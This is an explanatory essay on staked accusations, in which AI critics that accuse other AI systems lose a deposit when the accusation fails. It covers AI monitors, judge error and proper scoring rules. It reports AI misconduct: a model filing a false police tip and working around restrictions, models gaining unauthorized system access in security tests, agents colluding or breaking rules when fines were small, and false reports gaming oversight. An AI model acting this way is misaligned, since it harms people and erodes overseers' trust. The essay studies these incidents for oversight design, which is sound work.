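# Making AI critics pay for false alarms: stakes, penalties and the judging of accusations

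## What a staked accusation is and what problem it addresses

A staked accusation is a claim of fault whose maker loses something if the claim fails. The idea has a long history in law and a shorter one in computing. AI systems now check much of the work and conduct of other AI systems, and a checking system gives up almost nothing by making an accusation, while someone else has to find out whether it is true. Under a staking scheme, the accusing system puts up money, reputation, access or training reward, and forfeits it if whoever judges the accusation rejects it.

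An incident in Philadelphia shows how little effort a false report can take. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the tip form on a police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and falsely claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street where the crime took place. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not rule out sending forms.

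The tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and never reached a homicide detective. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event, a delay the department called "unacceptable". Unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families", the police said in a statement carried by Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reported that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives about the matter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed this kind of form submission among behaviors that had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair for the murder investigation, partly because the tip went to spam, but it leaves out the time officials spent on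 the aftermath.

The tip was not an accusation in the sense used in the rest of this subject, because Claude was not checking anyone's work and named no suspect. But as with an accusation, sending it took only a few seconds, and other people had to deal with everything that followed. If the form had asked for a refundable five-dollar deposit, the ban on purchases might have stopped Claude. It also might not have, because Anthropic described most of the incidents it disclosed as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The deposit would also have deterred some human witnesses whom the police need.

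### Who pays for a false alarm

Here, a critic is an AI system that examines another system's output or conduct and may accuse it of a fault. A false alarm is an accusation against something that was acceptable. Who bears the consequences of a false alarm depends a good deal on where the critic is used.

Some critics can block an action before it happens. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after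 the other three. A false alarm here hinders the accused agent and delays the user whose job stalls. The disruption is usually small, because the reviewer gives its reasons and Codex recovers by itself more than half the time. It grows if the reviewer keeps refusing, since the system halts the whole run after repeated denials.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a harsher gate, a classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment. A flag blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so a mistaken flag wastes the entire run and someone's attention.

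Critics also read records after the event, and then the investigator carries most of the burden. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched for further cases. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents but missed a batch that contained a fourth. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The 9.2 million flags were not accusations of misconduct, but each one still needed a second look, and no company could have paid people to review that many.

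When a report goes to an outsider, the investigator never agreed to do the work. This happens with police tips and with the AI-written vulnerability reports that software maintainers now have to sort.

False accusations also hurt later accusers, including honest ones, because people who have seen many pointless warnings stop reading them and may miss one that matters. Before OpenAI introduced its reviewer, Codex users had to approve each step outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users responded to the interruptions by switching to a mode with no enforced restrictions, a sizable minority wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with "python", and others approved requests without understanding them. Those prompts were requests for permission, so the parallel with accusations is loose, but the habit seems likely to carry over.

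### The parts of a scheme

A staking scheme needs a critic, an accused (the system whose output or action is in question) and a judge, which can be a person, a model, a court or a program. The critic examines an item and either stays silent or makes an accusation, which puts a stake at risk. If the judge upholds the accusation, the critic gets its stake back plus a reward. If the judge rejects it, the critic loses the stake.

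Where the stake goes is easy to treat as bookkeeping, but each destination gives somebody a new motive:

- Paid to the accused, it compensates for the disruption. It also makes it profitable to look guilty while being innocent, so as to draw accusations and collect on them.
- Paid to the judge, it covers the cost of the investigation, and the judge now earns more by rejecting accusations than by upholding them.
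- Paid into a common fund, it can finance the rewards. The fund then runs short if critics become accurate, since accurate critics forfeit little and collect a lot.
- Destroyed, it tempts nobody, and the accused and the judge go unpaid.

A stake changes an AI critic's behavior only if something connects the loss to that behavior. This could be an operator who pays for the loss and then adjusts or replaces the critic, a training process that makes behavior that leads to losses rarer, or a rule that shuts off access when the deposit runs out. A critic that tracks its balance and takes it into account would also provide this connection, but a designer should test for this before relying on it.

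### Precision, recall and a running example

Precision and recall describe how well a critic does. Precision is the share of its accusations that are right, and recall is the share of real faults it catches. A critic can score well on one and badly on the other, and the result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of examined items that are faulty.

Take a platform that checks 1,000 agent actions a day, of which 10 are violations. The base rate is 1%. The critic catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 actions. On an average day that gives:

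| | Violations | Acceptable actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Not accused | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

So the critic makes about 58 accusations a day, and about 15% of them are right (9 out of 58.5). Most people find this surprisingly low for a critic that catches nine violations in ten and clears 95% of innocent actions. The reason is that the innocent actions outnumber the violations 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

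precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The formula shows that, in this example, a designer can improve precision more by reducing false alarms than by raising recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 15% to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% lifts it to 27%. Precision also depends on how common violations are. If the original critic worked on a platform where 10% of actions were violations, two thirds of its accusations would be right. A precision figure from a test set full of planted faults is therefore a very poor guide to precision in daily use.

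The figures for Codex suggest what a good current critic can do. The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior, close to the recall in the example. It also denied about 0.9% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If that rate replaces the 5% in the example, the critic makes about nine false alarms and nine correct accusations a day, a precision of one half. This estimate is rough because it combines recall on synthetic cases with a denial rate on real ones. It also assumes that the users were right to approve the requests, but some approved without understanding them, so a few of the denials may have been correct.

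When serious incidents are very rare, even an excellent critic will make mostly false accusations. Anthropic's search found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts. A critic that caught all four but wrongly accused one innocent transcript in a million would have raised about 480 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its accusations would have been right.

Suppose each accusation on the platform takes a person 20 minutes to investigate. The investigations then take 19.5 hours a day, of which 16.5 are spent on actions that were fine. The critic bears none of this burden. A scheme that pays for upheld accusations and charges nothing for rejected ones makes this worse, because the critic does best by flagging all 1,000 actions. Recall is then perfect, but precision is 1% and the judge has to check everything by hand. A stake that is too low encourages the same kind of excessive flagging.

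A stake that is too high discourages useful accusations. If one rejected accusation wipes out the earnings from fifty good ones, critics do best to accuse only when they are nearly certain. Doubtful actions then go through, including those where a second look would have exposed a real violation. I think this error is harder to correct than setting the stake too low, because staff notice a flood of accusations by the end of the first morning, while a lack of accusations looks the same as a platform where nothing is going wrong. The operator can tell the difference only by also checking actions that no critic accused.

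### Does anyone run such a scheme?

No AI critic in public use appears to put up money or any similar deposit that it loses when its accusation against another AI system fails. Small or private deployments may exist. The Codex reviewer, for one, does not work this way: OpenAI tracks how often users override it and which commands it keeps flagging, which helps engineers to improve it, but a mistaken denial costs the reviewer nothing. (Docking a critic's reward during training also counts as a stake in the broad sense, and researchers have more experience with that.)

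The live system closest to staked accusation is Mira, a network that breaks AI outputs into separate claims and has independent verifiers assess them. According to CoinDesk, verifiers deposit Mira's own token to get work, earn rewards for accurate performance, and risk losing their deposit if they consistently deviate from the consensus. They stake their tokens on verdicts about claims they are given, whereas an accuser chooses whether to come forward. Because the penalty is for disagreeing with other verifiers rather than for being wrong, a verifier that reliably spotted a fault the others missed could lose its deposit.

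Other candidates are further from being used in practice. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for AI agents that deal with one another on the Ethereum blockchain, lists "stake-secured re-execution" among several ways to validate an agent's work, in which somebody runs the task again with a deposit behind the result. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, and it has separate registries for agents' identities, clients' feedback and the results of such checks. The standard therefore provides a place to record a staked check but doesn't require anyone to make one. In the *ERC-8004* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer goes further and describes a registry of "watchtowers" that must post a stake to join and can lose it, together with a contract that settles disputes over tasks. This design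 roughly matches a staked accusation, but the developer is describing the team's own software, and the description is not evidence that agents are accusing each other and losing deposits.

Rewards without stakes are easier to find. In *Verifiable AI*, MiroMind offers subscribers $100 for each acknowledged error in its AI's answers, from a pot of $10 million. The accusers are human, and there is no stated penalty for a failed claim. The word "acknowledged" suggests that the company itself decides which claims succeed.

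A designer therefore has to draw on related work, which includes AI experiments (in some of them, agents report each other), the experience of software security teams, and three older bodies of work. Forecasting research supplies proper scoring rules, which are payment formulas under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability it believes. American false-claims law lets a private person, called the relator, sue on the government's behalf for fraud and keep a share of what the government recovers. Blockchain protocols use slashing, which automatically confiscates a participant's deposit when the participant does something the protocol's rules count as a violation.

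## Setting the size of the stake and the reward

A critic that is thinking of making an accusation faces a bet. Call the reward *R* and the stake *S*, and suppose for now that the judge never errs. A critic that believes the accusation is right with probability *p* expects to win *pR* and to lose (1 − *p*)*S*. Silence earns nothing, so accusing pays on average when

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*S*, which rearranges to *p* > *S* / (*R* + *S*)

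The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With a $50 stake and a $50 reward, it is 50%. With a $10 stake and the same reward, the critic expects to gain by accusing whenever its confidence is above 17%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies the same rule to the question of when a language model should decline to answer. A correct answer gains 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and declining scores zero, so answering scores better on average than declining when the chance of being right exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer gains 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper's warning applies equally to critics, since the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its real chance of being right.

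### What the designer wants

The designer has a different sum to do. Let *V* be the value of a true catch, *c* the cost of investigating an accusation, and *h* the harm that a false alarm does on top of that cost, such as a stalled job. The designer wants the accusation when

*pV* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*V* + *h*) > *c* + *h*, so the threshold is

*p* > (*c* + *h*) / (*V* + *h*)

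Take the platform from the previous section, where a person needs 20 minutes to investigate each accusation. At $60 an hour, *c* is $20. Say that a catch is worth $400 and that a false alarm does $80 of harm. The designer then wants accusations whenever *p* exceeds 100/480, or about 0.21. Nearly four in five accusations right at that threshold are false alarms, and the designer should want them anyway, because a single $400 catch pays for a good many mistakes. (OpenAI's code reviewer has a published objective of the same form, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, set out.)

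To make the critic's threshold match the designer's, set the two expressions equal and solve for the stake:

*S* = *R*(*c* + *h*) / (*V* − *c*)

A $50 reward therefore needs a stake of 50 × 100/380, or about $13.

This works because the critic's reward and stake are proportional to the designer's own gains and losses. A correct accusation brings the designer $400 less the $20 investigation, and a false alarm costs it $20 plus $80. If the designer passed these amounts on in full, the critic would receive $380 for a correct accusation and pay $100 for a false alarm. The $50 reward and $13 stake are about 13% of those amounts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for an AI auditor that earns a reward for each catch, pays for each false positive and bears a cost for every audit.

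The threshold here depends only on the ratio of stake to reward, so a $5 reward with a $1.32 stake would leave it unchanged. The absolute size of the two amounts has to be chosen on other grounds.

The critic in the previous section made nine correct accusations and 49.5 false alarms on an average day. With a reward of $50 and a stake of $13, it would lose about $200 a day, and if it cannot tell its stronger suspicions from its weaker ones, it does best to stop accusing. That is the right outcome for the designer, who would lose about $1,500 a day on those accusations. A critic with nine correct accusations and nine false alarms would earn about $330 a day and bring the designer about $2,500 before the designer pays it.

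### When the judge makes mistakes

Now let the judge uphold true accusations with probability *s* and false ones with probability *f*. (The letter *f* stood for the critic's false-alarm rate earlier. From here on it is the judge's error.) An accusation that is right with probability *p* succeeds with probability *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The critic compares that figure with *S*/(*R* + *S*), so its threshold becomes

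*p* > (*S*/(*R* + *S*) − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judge upholds 90% of true accusations and 10% of false ones. If the designer leaves the stake at $13, the critic starts accusing at a confidence of 0.14 instead of 0.21. To restore the 0.21 threshold, the designer has to raise the stake to about $18, which makes *S*/(*R* + *S*) equal to 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.8, or about 0.27.

The judge's unreliability raises the stake because most accusations near a low threshold are false, so the judge's errors mostly reward critics for false ones. A designer who wanted 80% confidence would instead set a smaller stake with the same judge, about $142 compared with $200 with a perfect judge. The low-threshold calculation assumes that a true accusation has its full value even if the judge wrongly rejects it. If the designer benefits only from upheld accusations, the right stake is nearer $20.

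There are hard limits on both sides. With this judge and a $50 reward, a stake below about $5.60 makes it profitable to accuse everything, including actions the critic knows to be innocent. A stake above $450 makes it unprofitable to accuse anything, even with certain knowledge of guilt. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, derive these limits for an employee who knows whether the firm has broken the law. In the notation used here, employees report only guilty firms when

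*f*/(1 − *f*) < *S*/*R* < *s*/(1 − *s*)

They point out that a sanction equal to the reward always falls inside this window if both of the court's error rates are below one half. That rule is useful for a witness who saw what happened, but an AI critic usually has only a suspicion. With this judge, an equal sanction and reward put the critic's threshold for reporting at 0.5, so it would not report suspicions between 0.21 and 0.5, which the designer wants to hear about.

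The judge's errors also change the behavior of the accused. In the same model, suppose a convicted firm pays a fine *F*. If employees report every firm, a guilty one pays with probability *s* and an innocent one with probability *f*, so obeying the law reduces the expected fine by only *F*(*s* − *f*). If employees report only guilty firms, obeying the law reduces it by *Fs*. Indiscriminate accusation therefore weakens deterrence and wastes the judge's time. Ivan Png, an economist who wrote on judicial error in 1986, made the general point that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both undermine deterrence because they narrow the gap between the expected penalties of the guilty and the innocent.

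A designer can also change how much evidence the judge requires. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, analyzes that choice as a trade-off between deterrence and "chilling costs", the losses that arise when people avoid useful conduct for fear of a mistaken penalty. A critic creates such a cost when it withholds a sound suspicion because it might lose its stake. Kaplow's model in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* sets the amount of enforcement, the size of the sanction and the required strength of evidence together. By analogy, a designer cannot calculate the stake once and keep it when the judge changes.

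### A rival with something to gain

So far the critic has gained only the reward. Suppose instead that a competitor of the accused gains *G* when a false accusation succeeds, perhaps because it takes over the accused agent's customers. The competitor knows that the accusation is false. It expects to gain *f*(*R* + *G*) and to lose (1 − *f*)*S*, so deterring it requires

*S* > *f*(*R* + *G*) / (1 − *f*)

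This applies the reasoning of Gary Becker's 1968 paper on crime to false accusations. Becker treated lawbreakers as people who weigh what they would gain against the chance and size of a punishment. A standard implication is that a larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of being caught.

If *G* is $1,000 and the judge upholds 10% of false accusations, the stake must exceed 0.1 × 1,050/0.9, or about $117, to deter the rival. Honest critics face the same stake, so their threshold rises to 0.75, although the designer still wants to hear every suspicion above 0.21. As a result, the scheme also deters most of the true accusations that critics are uncertain about.

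How bad the conflict is depends largely on the judge. In the figures below, the reward stays at $50, the rival's gain at $1,000 and the share of true accusations upheld at 90%.

| False accusations upheld | Stake that just deters the rival | Honest critic's threshold at that stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $117 | 0.75 |
| 5% | $55 | 0.56 |
| 2% | $21 | 0.32 |
| 1% | $11 | 0.19 |

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents put down deposits and report each other for collusion. It uses the formula above without *G* to argue that a large enough deposit makes false reports unprofitable. But a successful reporter receives the deposits of all the agents named, and stakes only one deposit of the same size. A false report against four agents therefore wins four deposits or loses one. It breaks even when the judge is wrong one time in five, whether the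 deposit is $10 or $10,000, so raising the deposit does not deter a false report that is already profitable. If the reporter also gains as a competitor when the four agents lose their deposits, a false report becomes more profitable still, though a larger deposit would make any gain of fixed size smaller in comparison.

### Two ways out

The designer can raise the reward along with the stake. Honest critics respond to the ratio between the two, while the rival's $1,000 gain is fixed, so raising both in proportion eventually deters the rival. With the 10% judge, the smallest amounts that do this and keep the honest threshold at 0.21 are a reward of about $440 and a stake of $160. Png's remedy for judicial error similarly combined higher damages, to restore deterrence, with a subsidy for the activity that mistaken liability discourages.

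But the designer now pays $440 for a catch worth $400, although forfeited stakes cover part of that payment. Such a reward also encourages another kind of fraud. If the accused loses less than $440 when the judge upholds an accusation, a critic and an accomplice can stage a violation, report it and share the difference.

A better judge is usually the more attractive solution. If the judge upholds only 1% of false accusations but still upholds 90% of true ones, a stake of about $12 gives honest critics the right threshold and also deters the rival, which takes only about $10.60. Better judging may cost more, but a single stake can still serve both purposes. If each investigation cost $60 instead of $20, the designer would want a threshold of 0.29, and a stake of about $18 would achieve it while still deterring the rival.

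The improvement has to be in accuracy, because a judge that only demands stronger evidence upholds fewer false accusations but also rejects more true ones. If *f* falls to 1% in this way and *s* drops from 90% to 50%, the stake that just deters the rival gives honest critics a threshold of 0.34, and half of their correct accusations fail. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy, which reduces both kinds of error, is the only policy with unambiguously good effects in their model. They advise against whistleblower rewards where courts are unreliable.

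With a $50 reward and a $1,000 gain for the rival, the two requirements are compatible only while *f*, the rate at which the judge upholds false accusations, is below about 1.15%. A designer who has never measured *f* can't know whether both requirements can be met. Measuring it requires many accusations already known to be false, because at a rate near 1.15% the judge would typically make only one mistake in a test of 100.

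### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume no risk aversion, so they count a dollar lost the same as a dollar won. An operator that weighs losses twice as heavily will treat a $13 stake like a $26 one, which raises its threshold from 0.21 to about 0.34. Halving the stake would correct for this, but it would also make false accusations cheaper for a rival that doesn't mind risk, and the designer generally can't tell which kind of operator it has.

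**Limited funds.** A $117 stake cannot deter a rival that has only $30 to lose. Per false accusation, the rival would gain an average of $105 from successes and lose an average of $27 from failures. Buccirossi and colleagues note that a whistleblower's wealth also limits monetary sanctions, and they recommend criminal penalties for fabricated reports. Criminal penalties have no obvious counterpart for a software agent, although a court could hold its operator responsible. Collecting the full stake in advance prevents unpaid penalties, but it excludes honest critics that do not have the money. It can also exclude good critics that have bad luck. With a perfect judge and the $13 stake, a critic that is right 30% of the time earns nearly $6 per accusation on average. If it starts with only enough money for ten stakes, however, it has about a 3% chance of losing them all in its first ten accusations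 and being unable to continue.

Writing up the evidence or facing retaliation from the accused may cost the critic something. If this cost is *k* whatever the verdict, the threshold under a perfect judge becomes (*S* + *k*)/(*R* + *S*). A $5 cost raises the example's threshold from 0.21 to 0.29, and the designer has to cut the stake to about $7 to bring it back. If the cost exceeds about $10.40, even a stake of zero leaves the threshold too high, and the designer has to raise the reward. Buccirossi and colleagues likewise find that when retaliation is possible, nobody reports if the reward is below a certain minimum. Liu and colleagues saw some sign of this with AI agents. With a deposit of 1,000 units, removing reporters' anonymity raised the collusion rate of agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 63% to 85%.

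**The cost of searching.** A critic has usually paid for its search before it decides whether to accuse, so the search cost doesn't change its threshold for accusing, but it does affect whether the critic searches at all. The accurate critic above earns about $330 from examining 1,000 actions, or 33 cents each. If each examination costs 40 cents in computing, the critic will stop searching, however well the designer has chosen the ratio of stake to reward. Doubling both amounts would make searching worthwhile again without changing the threshold. The search cost is the most practical guide so far to how large the reward should be.

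**A changing base rate.** The accused may respond to how closely critics watch. Agarwal and colleagues model an auditor that decides whether to check a "solver", the system that produces the answers, knowing only how often the solver misbehaves. When violations are rarer than the auditor's break-even probability, the auditor expects to lose by checking, so it stops. Violations then become more frequent until checking is worthwhile again. The two sides balance only when the violation rate equals the break-even probability, which is 21% with the figures above. In the model, harsher penalties for the solver reduce the auditing needed to hold the violation rate there, but they don't lower the rate itself. A higher stake for the auditor raises it. Agarwal and colleagues also find that the balance is unstable, so they adjust the rewards repeatedly during training. The model fits a critic that is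 choosing where to look more closely than it fits one that already has evidence, but it is a reason to expect that a stake high enough to stop rivals may also lead to more violations.

**Gains from the accusation itself.** This omission does the most damage. Suppose the platform suspends an accused agent during the inquiry, and the rival gains *D* from the suspension whatever the verdict. Deterrence now requires

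*S* > (*f*(*R* + *G*) + *D*) / (1 − *f*)

A more accurate judge no longer solves the problem, because the rival would still gain *D* even if the judge were perfect. If the suspension is worth $200 to the rival, the stake must be about $213 even with the accurate 1% judge, and honest critics stay silent unless they are 90% sure. Under the $12 stake that seemed to serve both purposes, the rival loses only about $1.50 on an average false accusation, so any delay worth more than that makes accusing profitable again. It is better to prevent accusations from having any effect before the verdict. Where the accused might do serious harm in the meantime, the platform may have to suspend it anyway, and then someone has to bear the losses from wrongful suspensions.

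### Whether AI agents respond to stakes

All of this assumes that the critic adjusts its behavior to what it stands to win and lose. Economists have argued for decades about how well that assumption describes people, and the evidence on AI agents is recent and mixed.

Some experiments turn out much as Becker would predict. Liu and colleagues ran simulations with ten agents in which completing a task earned 100 units and agents caught colluding lost their deposits. With no deposit, every model they tested colluded all the time. When the models' sampling was as predictable as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2,000. With more random sampling, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero in all the models. Their evidence on false reports is much weaker. The experimenters assigned agents to make false reports, and those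 agents ended with about 6,000 units, compared with 7,000 for honest ones. The difference equals the forfeited deposit of 1,000, so the result shows that the penalty was applied but not whether it would have deterred an agent free to choose.

In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime also fell as the researchers described harsher punishments to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was playing members of a society. But the model may have reproduced what it had learned about how people react to punishment, so a critic doing its own job might not behave the same way.

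A small penalty can reduce compliance. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required suppliers to have an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt said only that the law required certification. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% when the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48% under the small fine, but five of the twelve models stayed at 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but these falls are too large to be noise.

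Okamoto and colleagues connect the result to a study of daycare centers, where parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they took it as a price. A critic told never to accuse without good evidence could likewise come to treat a $13 penalty as the price of a false alarm. Nobody seems to have tested that directly, so a designer should compare the critic's false alarms with and without the stake in its prompt, because the critic may do better without it.

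Other models barely respond to the size of the penalty. The closest tests let a model answer a question or abstain, which is the same bet as accusing or staying silent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating a confidence threshold in the test instructions, with a matching penalty for wrong answers, such as 9 points for a threshold of 0.9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points against a reward of one point. Over that range, the chance of being right needed to break even rises from 9% to 99%, so a model that followed the incentive would answer freely at the lowest penalty and almost never at the highest. The models tested hardly changed their behavior and kept answering hard questions even when the penalties made their losses enormous. Explicitly telling them to use their own confidence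 when deciding made almost no difference.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that models can abstain often while barely responding to the stated threshold. In twelve versions of small open models, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier test abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds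 of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had never answered.

Penalties that arrive after the event may not teach an agent anything. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of agents running on Grok models, where agents could report crimes and the town punished proven offenders. In one of their studies, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and that agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Its prompt had pushed it toward crime, so it was a hard case to deter. More certain proof did seem to help with the others. When reporters could draw on a signed record of every action, the town confirmed 92% of reports instead of 42%, and crime was lower in four of five paired runs. The company behind the study makes the record system, which is partly why the researchers registered their plans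 in advance.

These results make it unwise to write a stake into a critic's prompt and assume that the critic will follow the break-even formula. It is more reliable to have the critic state its confidence and let an ordinary program make the accusation only when that confidence is above the threshold. The designer can score the stated confidence separately, and the stake gives the operator a reason to set the program well. Wang and colleagues tried the equivalent for question answering. On a very hard exam with high penalties, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 on a normalized scale when it decided for itself whether to answer, and −0.09 when a program applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. This was a large improvement, but abstaining every time would have scored zero. The model was so confident in its wrong answers that answering was not worthwhile even with the correct threshold.

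Correcting the confidence figures against past results helps if those results come from the same kind of work. Moon's external threshold did well at 0.5 when its corrections came from the questions being tested. When corrections from one trivia collection were applied to another, it did worse at 0.75 than never answering. An operator who moves a critic from reviewing code to reviewing financial transactions will therefore probably need a fresh set of judged accusations before relying on the old threshold.

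## Asking for a probability and scoring it

If a critic makes an accusation whenever its confidence exceeds 21%, the judge can't tell whether it was 22% or 95% sure when it accused, or whether it was 20% or one-in-a-million sure when it stayed silent. The judge needs those differences to decide which cases to open first, and the designer needs them to adjust the threshold when the consequences of mistakes change. If critics reported probabilities, the designer could change the threshold without changing the critics' rewards and penalties.

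A critic can state a high probability as easily as it can make an accusation, so it could attract attention by reporting 0.95 every time. Proper scoring rules address this by rewarding the critic according to how its probability compares with the truth, once someone has established whether the accusation is correct.

### Two scores that reward honesty

Let *y* be 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't, let *p* be the critic's actual belief that it is real, and let *r* be the probability the critic reports. (The letter *r* stood for recall earlier.) The Brier score, which dates from 1950, charges the critic (*r* − *y*)². A critic with belief *p* expects to pay

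*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The critic cannot change the last term. The first term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the critic does best by reporting its actual estimate.

Squaring the distance is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between *r* and *y*, a critic with a belief of 0.3 would have an expected penalty of 0.3 + 0.4*r*, which it would minimize by reporting zero. Levinstein (2017) makes the same point in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* with a ball drawn from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Under the plain distance, somebody who assigns each color a probability of zero scores better than somebody who assigns each a third, whichever ball is drawn.

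The logarithmic score is ln *r* if the fault is real and ln(1 − *r*) if it isn't. Both are negative, so these too are charges. The expected score, *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), is highest at *r* = *p*, so honest reporting is again best. But a critic that reports 0.01 for a real fault loses 4.6 points, one that reports one in a million loses 13.8, and one that reports zero loses an infinite amount, which no deposit can cover. A designer can keep the loss finite by restricting the allowed reports, for example to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the loss at 6.9 points, or by adding a small constant inside the logarithm, as *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) does.

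The logarithmic score is useful where small probabilities matter. Under the Brier score, a critic that assigns a fault a one in 1,000 chance of being real but reports zero loses only a millionth of a point in expectation. That misreport hardly matters when the fault is a typo, but it matters when the fault is that an agent might delete a hospital's records.

### Paying for improvement over the base rate

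Raw Brier scores flatter lazy critics. On the platform where 1% of actions are violations, a critic that looks at nothing and reports 0.01 every time pays an average of 0.0099 points, which looks close to perfect. The designer can correct for this by paying the critic only for what it adds to the base rate *b*:

payment = (*b* − *y*)² − (*r* − *y*)²

The first term doesn't depend on the report, so the incentive to be honest survives. An honest critic expects to earn (*p* − *b*)², and a critic that merely repeats the base rate earns exactly zero. With *b* = 0.01 and a scale of $100 per point, the payments are:

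| Reported probability | If the fault is real | If it is not | Expected, if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +$17 | −$1 | $0.81 |
| 0.20 | +$34 | −$4 | $3.61 |
| 0.60 | +$82 | −$36 | $34.81 |
| 0.95 | +$98 | −$90 | $88.36 |

The critic that reports a probability of 0.60 gains 0.82 points if it is right and loses 0.36 if it is wrong, for an expected gain of 0.35. The stake now grows with the critic's confidence, so the critic risks very little by voicing a tentative suspicion.

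Suppose the truth about every action eventually comes out. The critic from the earlier example, which makes nine correct accusations and 49.5 false alarms a day, could honestly report 0.15 on the actions it finds suspicious and 0.001 on the rest, and would earn about $129 a day. Under the $50 reward and $13 stake, its best choice was to stay silent. The critic with nine correct accusations and nine false alarms a day would earn about $440.

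The benchmark *b* has to be roughly right. If the designer sets it at 0.10 when the true rate is 0.01, a critic that knows only the true rate can earn 81 cents per action, or $810 a day, by reporting that rate every time without doing any work.

It also matters that the payment is a difference rather than a ratio. Weather forecasters often use a "skill score", which divides the improvement over a benchmark by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that such ratios generally fail to reward honesty, even when the underlying score does. The distortion can be large when faults are rare. If the designer computes the ratio separately for each action, the division multiplies the penalty for suspecting an innocent action by 10,000, and a critic that is 60% sure of a fault does best by reporting a probability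 of about 0.00015. The distortion shrinks when one ratio covers many forecasts.

### A fixed stake is a score with one threshold

The reward *R* and stake *S* from the previous section also form a scoring rule. The critic reports a probability *r*, and a program accuses whenever *r* exceeds *S*/(*R* + *S*). An honest report gives the critic the best expected score, but so does any other report on the same side of that threshold, which is why Levinstein calls rules of this kind "merely proper". Under a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score, an honest report has a better expected score than any other.

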